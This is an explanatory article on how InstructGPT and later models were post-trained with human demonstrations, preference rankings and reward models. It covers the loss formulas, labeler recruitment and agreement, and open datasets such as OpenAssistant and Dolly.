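# Training language models on human demonstrations and preferences: InstructGPT and what human-written data adds

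## Why a text predictor has to be taught to follow instructions

InstructGPT is a group of language models that OpenAI announced in January 2022. OpenAI started from GPT-3, a model that continues whatever text a user types, and trained it further on answers written by people and on people's rankings of the model's own outputs. Training on the rankings is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI released ChatGPT ten months later and wrote at its launch that it had used the same methods, with slight differences in data collection. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama 2 and 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron among the models whose developers later used RLHF.

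### Continuing a text and answering a request

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, had 50,257 of them. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{k=1}^{n} p(x_k \mid x_1,\dots,x_{k-1})$$

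During pretraining, developers adjust the model to give high probability to each next token in a very large body of text, most of it from the internet. To generate new text, a program draws one token from the model's probabilities, appends it and repeats. The text a user supplies is the prompt, and the text the model adds is the response.

Under this objective, a request is text to be continued like any other. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post that announced InstructGPT, compares how GPT-3 and InstructGPT responded to the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 produced more requests of the same sort, asking for explanations of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution for a six-year-old. InstructGPT's response began "People went to the moon, and they took pictures of what they saw." Jan Leike, who then led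 alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 continues the prompt as if it were on some random web page. A page that contains one such request could well be a list of them, so GPT-3's response was not an error by the standard of pretraining.

OpenAI chose that example to illustrate the problem, and GPT-3 did not always fail in this way. In the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 what a certain list in a short program was for. It produced four multiple-choice options, like those on an exam, but on repeated tries it answered the question about half the time. A pretrained model can answer questions, but it has no particular tendency to do so.

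Making the predictor larger does not remove the problem. Lambert gives the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta with more than twice as many parameters as GPT-3. The model correctly continues with George W. Bush, but then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built by training that base model further, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

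Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Post-training is the wider term for all training that follows pretraining and shapes how the model behaves. The Llama example suggests why a modest amount of post-training can have a large effect, since the base model already had the fact. OpenAI said its procedure "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users struggled to reach by careful wording of prompts. It argued that the procedure was too small to teach the model much that was new, because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining.

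### Why collect preferences

InstructGPT's training begins with the obvious method, which is to show the model good answers to imitate. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes weaknesses of imitation. The model learns to match the example text token by token, so the training objective does not distinguish a serious error, such as an invented fact, from a trivial one, such as a different synonym. The objective also pushes the model to reproduce the poor examples in the data along with the good ones.

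Another option is to train the model to maximise a formula for quality, which works for a game with a score. For summaries, researchers had long used ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference written by a person, but ROUGE scores correlate poorly with people's opinions of summaries. There is no serious formula for the quality of a tactful email or a story about a frog.

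People can often recognise a good result when they see one. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explicitly assumed for their research programme that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They noted an exception for yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer takes as much work as finding it unless the answer comes with a checkable explanation. Whether the assumption holds depends on the task and the judge, and the early experiments with text showed how it can fail.

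In this field, a preference is a person's judgement that one response to a prompt is better than another, and a comparison is a record of that judgement. Researchers collect comparisons more often than scores out of ten because people compare responses more consistently than they score them.

### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to modern neural networks. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its policy (the rule that turns a situation into probabilities over actions) to get more reward. Christiano and colleagues hid the true reward from the program and showed people pairs of one- or two-second video clips, asking which was better. They trained a second network to predict those choices and used its output as the reward. On eight simulated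 robotics tasks, training with 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. On seven Atari games, 5,500 comparisons gave mixed results. The method also taught a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no true reward, using 900 comparisons collected in under an hour.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, moved the method to text. Their step was to treat a pretrained language model, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, as a policy that already exists. Hold the prompt $x$ fixed, and the model's probability for a response $y$ is

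$$\pi(y \mid x)=\frac{p(xy)}{p(x)}$$

where $xy$ is the prompt followed by the response. About 5,000 human judgements were enough to shift the style of short continuations. For summaries they used 60,000, and the models learned to copy whole sentences from the source. The labelers, the people paid to judge the outputs, had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none to penalise copying, and copying is a safe way to be accurate. Some of them may also have looked for copied text as a quick check. On one of the summary tasks the researchers agreed with the labelers' pick among four options only 46% of the time, against about 60% among themselves. The training had worked, in the sense that labelers liked the output. It had fitted the model to judgements that the researchers did not fully share.

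Stiennon and colleagues responded mostly by changing how they worked with labelers. They gave labelers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and tracked how often they agreed with researchers, which was 77% of the time when comparing pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Labelers preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback to the Reddit posters' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries, the figure was 43%. Part of the gain came from length, because the feedback models wrote longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered their scores by about five points, leaving the larger feedback model, with 6.7 billion parameters, at about 65%.

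InstructGPT applied the same method, previously used for one task, to whatever OpenAI's customers typed. The training had three steps. First, a team of about 40 contractors wrote example answers, called demonstrations, for about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. Second, labelers ranked several model outputs for the same prompt, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which scores a response by predicting how much people would like it. Third, the fine-tuned model responded to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the responses without human review, and OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more probable. Labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

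### Where RLHF stands in 2026

In 2022 these three steps made up nearly all of post-training. Lambert now describes RLHF as one part of it. He says SFT teaches the question-and-answer format, while training on preferences shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. The newest part is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which replaces the reward model with a correctness check. A response gets the reward if, for example, its final answer to a math problem is right or its code passes the tests.

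Where such checks exist, developers often leave preferences out. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every prompt in that model's reinforcement learning data has an unambiguous check, so a reward model would only add noise. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, notes that work on reasoning and on agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps) often skips preference tuning. The same developer may use preferences for one model and not for another. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA puts the larger Super model through SFT, RLVR and RLHF, and then trains it to imitate several specialised versions, including one for alignment. The smaller Lightning model gets only SFT and RLVR.

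RLHF is now used less for mathematics and code, but it remains in use for tasks where nobody can write a program to check the answer. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a Chinese open model, describes separate reinforcement learning stages for reasoning and for agent tasks. A general stage follows, which aims for empathy and natural style, among other things, and combines fixed rules with learned reward models. RLHF is also no longer done in a single pass. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers of production systems keep updating the preference data, the reward models and the prompts they test on.

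Post-training also takes up a larger share of compute than it used to. By Lambert's figures, it used about 5% of the total compute for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, and he reports steep growth since. He thinks the view that post-training only unlocks abilities the model already has holds for light post-training like InstructGPT's, but fits heavily post-trained frontier models less and less.

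### The three parts of a training example

At all these stages, a training example has up to three parts: a prompt, a response and a judgement of the response. Each part can come from a person or a model, which makes eight combinations, and the judgement can also come from a program that checks answers. The usual labels, "human data" and "synthetic data", do not distinguish between these combinations.

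| Data | Prompt | Response | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, demonstrations | Customers and labelers | Labelers | None; the answer itself is the target |
| InstructGPT, comparisons | Customers and labelers | Models | Labelers |
| InstructGPT, reinforcement learning | Customers | The model in training | Reward model fitted to labelers' rankings |
| Rufus-Air, RLHF stage | People, from a public dataset | The model in training | Publicly available reward model |

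The second row is what most people mean by human preference data, and models wrote every response in it. If synthetic data means data in which a model supplied at least one part, RLHF has used synthetic data from the beginning. The last row comes from *Rufus-Air* (2026), a post-training recipe that uses no newly collected human labels. Its RLHF stage uses the prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences, but not the preferences themselves. Any human judgement left in that stage comes indirectly, through a reward model that somebody else trained.

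"Synthetic" is just as broad a term. The first stage of Tülu 3 used about a million examples drawn mostly from other models, such as GPT-4o, so there it means the answers the model imitates. In Rufus-Air's RLHF stage, it covers the responses and the scores but not the prompts. The claim that human data carries preferences that synthetic data misses is therefore at least three claims, any of which could be true while the others are false. People's prompts may reveal wants that model-written prompts would miss. Their answers may have qualities that model-written answers lack, and their judgements may differ from a model's on the same pair of responses.

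Christiano and colleagues ran an early test of the third claim. They kept the tasks and the learning method the same but varied the judge, using either people or a program that read off the true reward. On most of the Atari games, people's comparisons worked about as well as the program's or slightly worse. On a simulated four-legged robot they worked clearly better, apparently because the instructions asked people to favour clips in which the robot stood upright. In the driving game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards passing another car, and the resulting player beat one trained directly on the game's score with a comparable algorithm. Because the human and programmed comparisons differed only in the judge, it is fairly clear that the judge caused the gap between their results. An experiment that changes the prompts, responses and judges together can't show which of them made the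 difference.

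## Prompts and demonstrations

To train a model on good answers, OpenAI first needed requests to answer. It had few because customers, who used GPT-3 through an API (an interface that lets outside software send text to the model), had learned to type text that GPT-3 would continue usefully. For example, someone who wanted names for a baby boy might type a numbered list with two names and leave the third line blank.

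### Where the prompts came from

Ouyang and colleagues therefore asked labelers to write the first prompts, which were of three kinds. For a plain prompt, the labeler invented any task, aiming for variety. For a few-shot prompt, which includes worked examples, the labeler wrote an instruction such as "Give the sentiment for a tweet" and several queries with their answers. The third kind was based on the uses that companies had listed in their applications for API access. One labeler read the applications and rewrote them as tasks vague enough not to identify the applicant, and other labelers wrote prompts for those tasks.

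OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT on this material and released it on the API as a beta in early 2021. Customers began sending instructions because the model responded to them, and most later prompts came from customers. The researchers used only prompts from the Playground, a web page where customers try models by hand, because a pop-up there could warn people that OpenAI might train on what they typed. They discarded prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, kept at most about 200 per customer and filtered personal information from the training prompts. They also put all of a customer's prompts into the same group (training, validation or test), so that the test prompts came from customers whose requests the model had never trained on.

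The table gives the number of training prompts for each step. PPO, or proximal policy optimization, is the reinforcement learning algorithm OpenAI used in the third step.

| Step | Prompts from labelers | Prompts from customers |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 0 | 31,144 |

Labelers supplied 89% of the prompts for fine-tuning, and customers supplied 80% of those for the reward model. Labelers thought up fewer separate tasks than the 89% suggests, because OpenAI could turn a few-shot instruction with ten queries and answers into ten training examples, each using one query as the question and the others as worked examples above it. The answers to such prompts are often a single word, like "Positive". The median demonstration was 18 tokens long for labelers' prompts and 39 for customers' prompts. The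 average lengths imply that the demonstrations, including those held back for validation, totaled about 620,000 tokens, roughly the length of five novels.

Labelers sorted the customers' prompts in the reward model's data by type of task. More than half were requests for open-ended generation (45.6%), such as a story about a bear who befriends a seal at the beach, or for brainstorming (11.2%). Open questions made up 12.4% and chat 8.4%, and the rest included rewriting, summarising, classification and extracting facts from a text.

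Public training collections of the time leaned towards classification and question answering, which together accounted for about 18% of what customers asked for. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two such collections, FLAN and T0. Both models did slightly worse on customers' prompts than the one trained on fewer than 13,000 demonstration examples, despite nearly eighty times as much training data. The researchers attributed this partly to the kinds of task and partly to a lack of variety in the public prompts. Their comparison changed the answers as well as the prompts, so it can't separate the effects of the two.

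### Who wrote the answers

OpenAI hired its 40 or so contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. Candidates took a screening test with four parts:

- They flagged text that could provoke strong negative feelings, and the researchers compared the flags with their own.
- They ranked several model outputs for the same prompt, again for comparison with the researchers' rankings.
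- They wrote answers to a few sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
- They named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group and used this question to get a team with a broad range.

The researchers looked for about 75% agreement on the first two parts and an average grade of 6 out of 7 on the third, but these were soft cutoffs and the final choice was subjective. Two of the four criteria measured agreement with OpenAI's own staff, so the people who wrote the demonstrations were selected partly for judging text as the researchers did. They also differed from the general public in age and nationality. Once hired, they worked closely with the researchers, as the labelers for the earlier summary experiments had. The researchers instructed them to put helpfulness to the user above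 truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data.

When a prompt came from a customer, the labeler had to infer what the customer wanted without seeing what they were working on. A customer might ask directly for a story about a wise frog, provide two frog stories and expect a third, or type the opening of one and expect the rest. One of the realistic examples in the InstructGPT paper reads, in full, "start with where". Labelers skipped prompts whose task was very unclear, and marked about 5% of the fine-tuning prompts as ambiguous.

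Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a labeler could read a prompt differently from how the user meant it. This matters for the claim that human data carries people's preferences, because the labeler knows a customer's wishes only from the wording of the request. The demonstration the labeler writes reflects a guess about those wishes and OpenAI's instructions on what a good answer is.

### What the model learns from a demonstration

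Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, where a loss is a number that training tries to make small. For a prompt $x$ and a demonstration $y$ made of the tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$, it is

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to the labeler's next token, given the prompt and the labeler's answer so far. The logarithm turns a product of probabilities into a sum, and the minus sign makes the result positive. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, and a very unlikely one adds a lot. The sum covers only the answer. Lambert explains that developers usually mask the prompt's tokens, or leave them out of the loss, so that the model learns to respond to requests rather than to predict them.

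Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the labeler wrote "The capital is Canberra". With made-up probabilities, and treating each word as one token, the loss adds up like this:

| Labeler's next token | Model's probability | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| capital | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| is | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Canberra | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| (end of answer) | 0.60 | 0.51 |
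| Total | | 2.92 |

Almost half of the loss comes from "Canberra". If training raises its probability to 0.75, that token's contribution falls to 0.29 and the total to 1.82. The last row is the marker for the end of the answer, and the model learns to stop by being trained to predict this marker like any other token. Training repeats this calculation over small batches of demonstrations, and after each batch it adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the average loss.

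Fine-tuning takes smaller steps than pretraining, with a learning rate that Lambert puts at usually a tenth to a hundredth of the pretraining value. It also takes little compute. Fine-tuning the largest InstructGPT model on demonstrations took about 0.13% of the compute that OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-3.

### Sixteen passes over the same answers

An epoch is one pass over the training data. To decide how many to run, developers usually measure the loss on held-out examples and stop when this validation loss begins to rise, which normally means that the model is memorising its training examples and getting worse on new ones. InstructGPT's validation loss rose after one epoch, but Ouyang and colleagues trained it for 16 because further epochs improved both its reward-model scores and its ratings from people. They chose the final model by its reward-model score on held-out prompts, which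 had predicted human preferences better than validation loss did.

The Australian example suggests how the two measures can diverge. Suppose repeated training has made the model nearly certain to open with "Canberra", as in "Canberra is the capital of Australia", so that it gives "The" a probability of only 0.02. If the labeler's version, which begins with "The", is in the validation set, its first token alone adds 3.9 to the loss, more than the whole answer did before. A person who asked the question would be just as happy with the model's answer. Validation loss measures how well the model predicts the wording one labeler chose, so it can rise even as the model's own answers get better.

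Other researchers have seen the same split. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports it for pretraining, in a one-billion-parameter model trained for 64 passes over its data. Validation loss rose, but the gap between the model's loss on correct answers and on wrong ones kept widening, and multiple-choice accuracy depends on that gap. For fine-tuning on long worked solutions, *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that accuracy kept rising with more epochs even as validation loss rose substantially. It attributes this to the model becoming more confident in its own patterns of reasoning, which differ from the held-out solutions but still work on new problems.

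Repeating the data does not always help, though. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) studied four datasets from companies' real tasks. There too, validation loss worsened after about two epochs, but further training did not improve the judged quality of the answers, and it made the models worse at following instructions in general. The data may partly explain the difference. A model had revised every answer until it passed the task's own evaluation, so the examples were more consistent than answers written by 40 people to all kinds of requests.

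*Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) tested a case where variety matters, giving a model 100 attempts at each programming problem and checking whether any of them worked. On one benchmark the success rate was 88.4% after one or two epochs and 87.2% after three, and the epoch with the lowest validation loss was among the best. The differences are small, but they fit the idea that repeated training on the same data narrows a model to fewer ways of answering. That would do little harm when a user reads one answer, but more when a developer wants many different ones. Sixteen epochs seem to have suited InstructGPT's data in particular. Choosing the model by the quality of its answers is easier to defend as a general practice, provided the reward model scores them accurately.

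The researchers needed a reward model from the second step to compute that score and finish the first, so the three steps of InstructGPT did not run in strict order. The 16-epoch model served as a baseline. For reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 separately for two epochs and mixed in 10% of pretraining text because this helped the later training.

### OpenAssistant and Dolly

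Companies rarely publish data of this kind. In 2023 a volunteer project, OpenAssistant, made an open equivalent consisting of conversations. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers contributed to a collection of 161,443 messages in 35 languages, mostly English and Spanish.

The volunteers built conversation trees in five steps. One volunteer wrote an opening prompt, and others checked it for spam and rated its quality. Volunteers then added replies, playing either the assistant or the person asking. Others rated these replies, and finally volunteers ranked the assistant replies to the same message. Because a message could have several replies, each conversation branched, and any path down from the opening prompt reads as one exchange.

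The website handed out this work one message at a time, so that a conversation could continue if a volunteer left. A follow-up question could therefore come from someone who hadn't asked the first one. A follow-up in OpenAssistant is a plausible next message, which is weaker evidence of what people want than the reaction of someone who needed the answer. The guidelines called for questions that reflect real needs, but discouraged typos, unclear requests and attempts to get around the assistant's limits, all of which real users produce.

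Writing answers was harder than asking questions because it often required looking things up, and the site gave more points for it. Contributors wrote so many opening prompts that the organisers ran a lottery to decide which ones to continue, and 52,159 of the 66,497 trees consist of a single prompt still waiting in the lottery. The 10,968 complete trees contain 92,365 messages, about eight each.

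Not all of the collection was written by people. It includes 8,576 messages that the project counts as synthetic, and some volunteers pasted in answers from ChatGPT despite a ban. Moderators searched for phrases such as "as a large language model" and removed the contributions of volunteers they caught, but Kilcher and colleagues concede that some model-written text probably got through. In a survey with 270 respondents, 89% were male and the median age was 26. A small number of very active volunteers wrote a large share of the messages.

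The open Falcon model with 40 billion parameters was fine-tuned on only the top-ranked conversations in this data. It scored 1,192 on a ranking of chat quality, ahead of ChatGPT's 1,110, but solved 9% of the problems on a programming test, against ChatGPT's 72%. A model could apparently learn to chat well from a few thousand good conversations without learning to program.

The project also trained reward models on the volunteers' rankings and used them for reinforcement learning, but this did not consistently improve on imitation. On a 30-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning raised the chat score from 979 to 1,068 but lowered the programming score from 20% to 15%. Kilcher and colleagues suspect the results were inconsistent partly because the volunteers ranked answers written by people, whereas InstructGPT's labelers ranked outputs from the model itself.

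Databricks, a data company, had a more commercial reason to collect human answers. It had trained its first Dolly model on data that a Stanford team had generated with OpenAI's API. Databricks chief executive Ali Ghodsi told SiliconANGLE (2023) that customers could not use Dolly commercially because OpenAI's terms forbade using such data to build a competing model. The company then held a contest in which its 5,000 employees wrote questions and answers, from summaries of Wikipedia passages to opinions on why people like comedy films. "We're trying to show the model how to behave," Ghodsi said in Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023). The contest produced about 15,000 pairs of requests and responses. Databricks released them under an open licence along with a 12-billion-parameter model, Dolly 2.0, as Willison noted in *Free Dolly*.

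By one rough measure, prompts written for a contest or a volunteer project covered about as wide a range of subjects as those of ordinary users. In *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) converted 500 prompts from each of seven collections into vectors that represent their meaning, and measured their average distance from the centre of their own collection. OpenAssistant's prompts scored 0.79, the same as ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had chosen to share. Dolly's scored 0.75, and a set of medical questions 0.55. These scores don't show whether the volunteers asked about the things users most want help with, or asked in the way users would.

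### The limits of imitation

Lambert recalls that soon after ChatGPT's release, sets of about 10,000 human-written examples gave the best results, and that large sets of model-written answers now work best on most tasks. But some limits of training on demonstrations come from imitation itself, and apply whether a person or a model writes the answers.

A demonstration gives only one of many acceptable answers, so imitation treats serious and trivial errors alike, as Stiennon and colleagues noted. In the Australian example, the model gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.25 at the fourth step, which leaves 0.75 for other tokens. If most of that is on "Sydney", the model is about to make a mistake, but if most is on "the", it may be about to write "the city of Canberra", which is fine. The loss is 2.92 in both cases. Training raises the probability of the labeler's token and lowers that of the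 alternatives, mostly the one the model had given the highest probability. To teach the model that "Sydney" is worse than "the city of Canberra", someone has to compare the two. Lambert similarly notes that RLHF shows a model which responses to avoid as well as which to prefer, and that it evaluates each response as a whole.

Imitation also depends on what the writer can produce. A labeler who can't write a good sonnet can't demonstrate one, even if they would recognise one. The writer's ability doesn't strictly limit the model's, because the model may have knowledge from pretraining that its labelers lack. InstructGPT could answer questions about code, although its fine-tuning data contained very little code. Developers can also improve the examples, as O'Neill and colleagues did by having each draft revised until it passed an evaluation. But someone then has to specify what counts as better,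 and the data is no longer pure imitation.

Labelers preferred the models trained with reinforcement learning to the one trained only to imitate demonstrations, which supports the argument but doesn't prove it. The imitation model was trained on demonstrations for only 1,430 customer prompts, while the later steps used tens of thousands, so some of the improvement may have come from training on more customer prompts.

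## Comparisons and the reward model

Comparisons include worse answers, which demonstrations lack. OpenAI collected rankings for 33,207 training prompts, more than two and a half times the number for which it had demonstrations.

### One ranking task

Ouyang and colleagues' InstructGPT paper includes screenshots of the labeling interface. In the example shown, the labeler judges several model-written summaries of a news article about research on parrots.

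The labeler first rates each summary on its own from 1 (worst) to 7 (best) and answers yes or no to a list of possible faults. The list covers failing to do the task, being inappropriate for a customer assistant, sexual or violent content, harmful advice, insults to a protected group and moral judgements. Labelers also recorded whether a response made up facts and whether it kept to any limits in the prompt. On the next screen, the labeler ranks all the summaries from best to worst. OpenAI encouraged ties between summaries that seemed about equally good.

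Labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Most responses came from models fine-tuned on demonstrations, and some came from models already trained with reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained the reward model only on these rankings. It used the labelers' ratings and yes/no answers to evaluate its finished models.

### Helpful, truthful and harmless

Labelers judged responses by whether they were helpful, truthful and harmless. The InstructGPT paper reproduces part of the instructions for the final evaluations, which explain these words mostly through examples:

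- A helpful response does what the user intended. It answers the question the user meant to ask, even if they worded it badly, and it doesn't ramble or assume that "the president" is the American one. It doesn't invent context either, so a polite reply to an email shouldn't claim that the user is free next weekend.
- A truthful response is accurate and doesn't mislead. A summary should use only what is in the text. If someone asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the response should correct the premise, because "It's not totally clear" would leave a false impression.
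- A harmless response doesn't cause physical, psychological or social harm to people, or damage property, the environment or important institutions. This rules out abuse, bad real-world advice, and sexual or violent content that nobody asked for.

These aims can conflict. In most cases, labelers had to rank the more truthful and harmless response higher. They could prefer the other response if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine, law or a loan application. In borderline cases, they asked themselves which response they would rather get from a customer assistant.

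The reward model learned from judgements that put helpfulness first, but labelers graded the finished models under a different priority.

OpenAI's researchers suspect that InstructGPT hedged too much partly because they had told labelers to reward answers that admit uncertainty. When they asked it what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it responded that there was no way to predict this accurately. Labeling instructions rarely become public, but Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of his course on post-training that OpenAI released the full InstructGPT instructions in 2022, and that he recovered a copy after the document was gone.

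### Turning a ranking into scores

Lambert explains that developers usually build a reward model from a language model. They replace its last layer, which produces probabilities for the next token, with one that produces a single score.

A ranking contains no scores, so the training needs an assumption about how scores relate to choices. The usual one comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Bradley and Terry. Each item $i$ has a positive strength $p_i$, and the probability that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ is

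$$P(i \succ j)=\frac{p_i}{p_i+p_j}$$

An item of strength 3 therefore beats one of strength 1 three times out of four. Since strengths must be positive and a network's output can be any number, developers write $p_i=e^{r_i}$ and have the network produce $r_i$. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$ gives

$$P(i \succ j)=\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}=\sigma(r_i-r_j)$$

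where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The odds of preferring $i$ are $e^{r_i-r_j}$ to 1, so the difference in scores is the logarithm of the odds. A lead of one point means odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a 73% chance of winning. A lead of two points means 88%.

Training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. As with demonstrations, taking the logarithm and adding a minus sign turns this into a loss to minimise. For a prompt $x$ with $K$ ranked responses, the loss is the average over all pairs:

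$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{(w,l)}\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the response the labeler ranked higher in each pair, $y_l$ is the one ranked lower, and $\binom{K}{2}=K(K-1)/2$ is the number of pairs.

Suppose a labeler ranks four responses in the order A, B, C, D, and the reward model currently scores them 1.5, 0.5, 0 and -1. The ranking contains six pairs:

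| Labeler's choice | Difference in score | Model's probability for that choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.0 | 73% | 0.313 |
| A over C | 1.5 | 82% | 0.201 |
| A over D | 2.5 | 92% | 0.079 |
| B over C | 0.5 | 62% | 0.474 |
| B over D | 1.5 | 82% | 0.201 |
| C over D | 1.0 | 73% | 0.313 |
| Mean | | | 0.264 |

A model that gave all four responses the same score would have a loss of 0.693 on every pair, so this one has learned something. Its largest loss is on B and C, which it scores in the right order but close together. If the labeler had ranked C above B, the loss on that pair would be 0.974 and the mean would rise to 0.347.

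The correction is larger when the model gave the labeler's choice a lower probability, because the slope of the loss equals one minus that probability. Training pushes B and C apart with a strength of 0.38, but A and D with a strength of only 0.08, because the model already gave a high probability to A being better.

### Why only differences matter

Adding 100 to all four scores doesn't change the differences between them, so the loss stays the same. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the offset by shifting the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations had a mean score of zero.

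That shift sets the overall level, but the loss never compares responses to different prompts. It would stay the same if the model added 5 to the score of every response to one prompt and subtracted 5 from the score of every response to another. A poem that scores 2 is therefore not necessarily better than a summary that scores 1. The scores are meaningful mainly for comparing responses to the same prompt.

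A single score also can't represent every pattern of preference. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores predicts all three choices. Lambert lists such cycles among several ways real preferences violate the assumptions behind a single score. Preferences also drift over time, depend on how the choice is framed, and combine separate qualities such as tone, accuracy and length. He still considers the Bradley–Terry model a useful approximation, and it is the standard choice.

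### Batches, passes and size

Ranking four responses to a prompt gives six pairs, and ranking nine gives 36. OpenAI's 33,207 training prompts therefore produced roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs before the researchers dropped ties.

When Ouyang and colleagues simply shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data. A response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so after shuffling, the model can train on the same text eight separate times in one pass. The researchers instead kept all the pairs from a prompt in one batch. The model then scores each response once, and all the pairs contribute to the same parameter update. Nine responses require nine runs of the model, far fewer than handling 36 pairs separately. The reward model also became much more accurate on held-out data. Each batch held 64 prompts and up to 2,304 pairs.

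OpenAI trained the reward model for only one epoch because more passes quickly worsened its validation loss. It had kept training on demonstrations despite a worsening validation loss, but a reward model's purpose is to predict which response people will choose, and its validation loss measures how well it does that.

The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when it scored responses from the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower validation loss, but its training was less stable. This especially mattered because OpenAI also used the reward model to initialize the value function, the network PPO uses to estimate expected reward. Using 175 billion parameters for both networks would also have made reinforcement learning require far more compute. In early tests, the 6-billion-parameter reward model trained reliably and led to equally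 strong final models.

### How much labelers agreed

InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. OpenAI also hired a separate group of held-out labelers from the same suppliers. This group took no screening test and produced no training data, and its members agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. Screening evidently wasn't needed to get labelers to agree, though it may have been useful for other reasons.

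Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the reward model had merely learned the habits of particular people. They divided their labelers into five groups, trained on data from four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. The reward models predicted labelers' choices 72.4% of the time for people in the training groups and 69.6% of the time for people in the held-out group. Most of what the models learned therefore carried over to other people, at least those hired in the same way and working under the same instructions.

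Disagreement among labelers limits how far above 72% the reward model's accuracy could go. Suppose every comparison divided labelers 84 to 16. Two labelers picked at random would then agree about 73% of the time, and a model that always predicted the majority's choice would be right 84% of the time. Now suppose labelers were unanimous on 45% of comparisons and evenly split on the rest. They would again agree about 73% of the time, but no model could be right more than about 73% of the time. Agreement figures alone therefore can't show whether the InstructGPT reward model was near its limit or well below it, and most comparisons were judged by only one labeler because of cost.

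Disagreement also changes the scores. If 73% of labelers prefer A to B, the loss is lowest when A's score is about one point higher than B's. If labelers split evenly, the loss is lowest when the scores are equal. Equal scores can mean that nobody minds which response they get, or that half the labelers strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other. The scores reflect how the votes divide, but not how strongly people feel or who voted which way. A reward model can therefore miss someone's preferences even when that person's judgements were in the data, because training averages them with other people's.

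### Anthropic's conversations

OpenAI's labelers judged responses to other people's requests. To build Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had the same person write the requests and judge the responses, as described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

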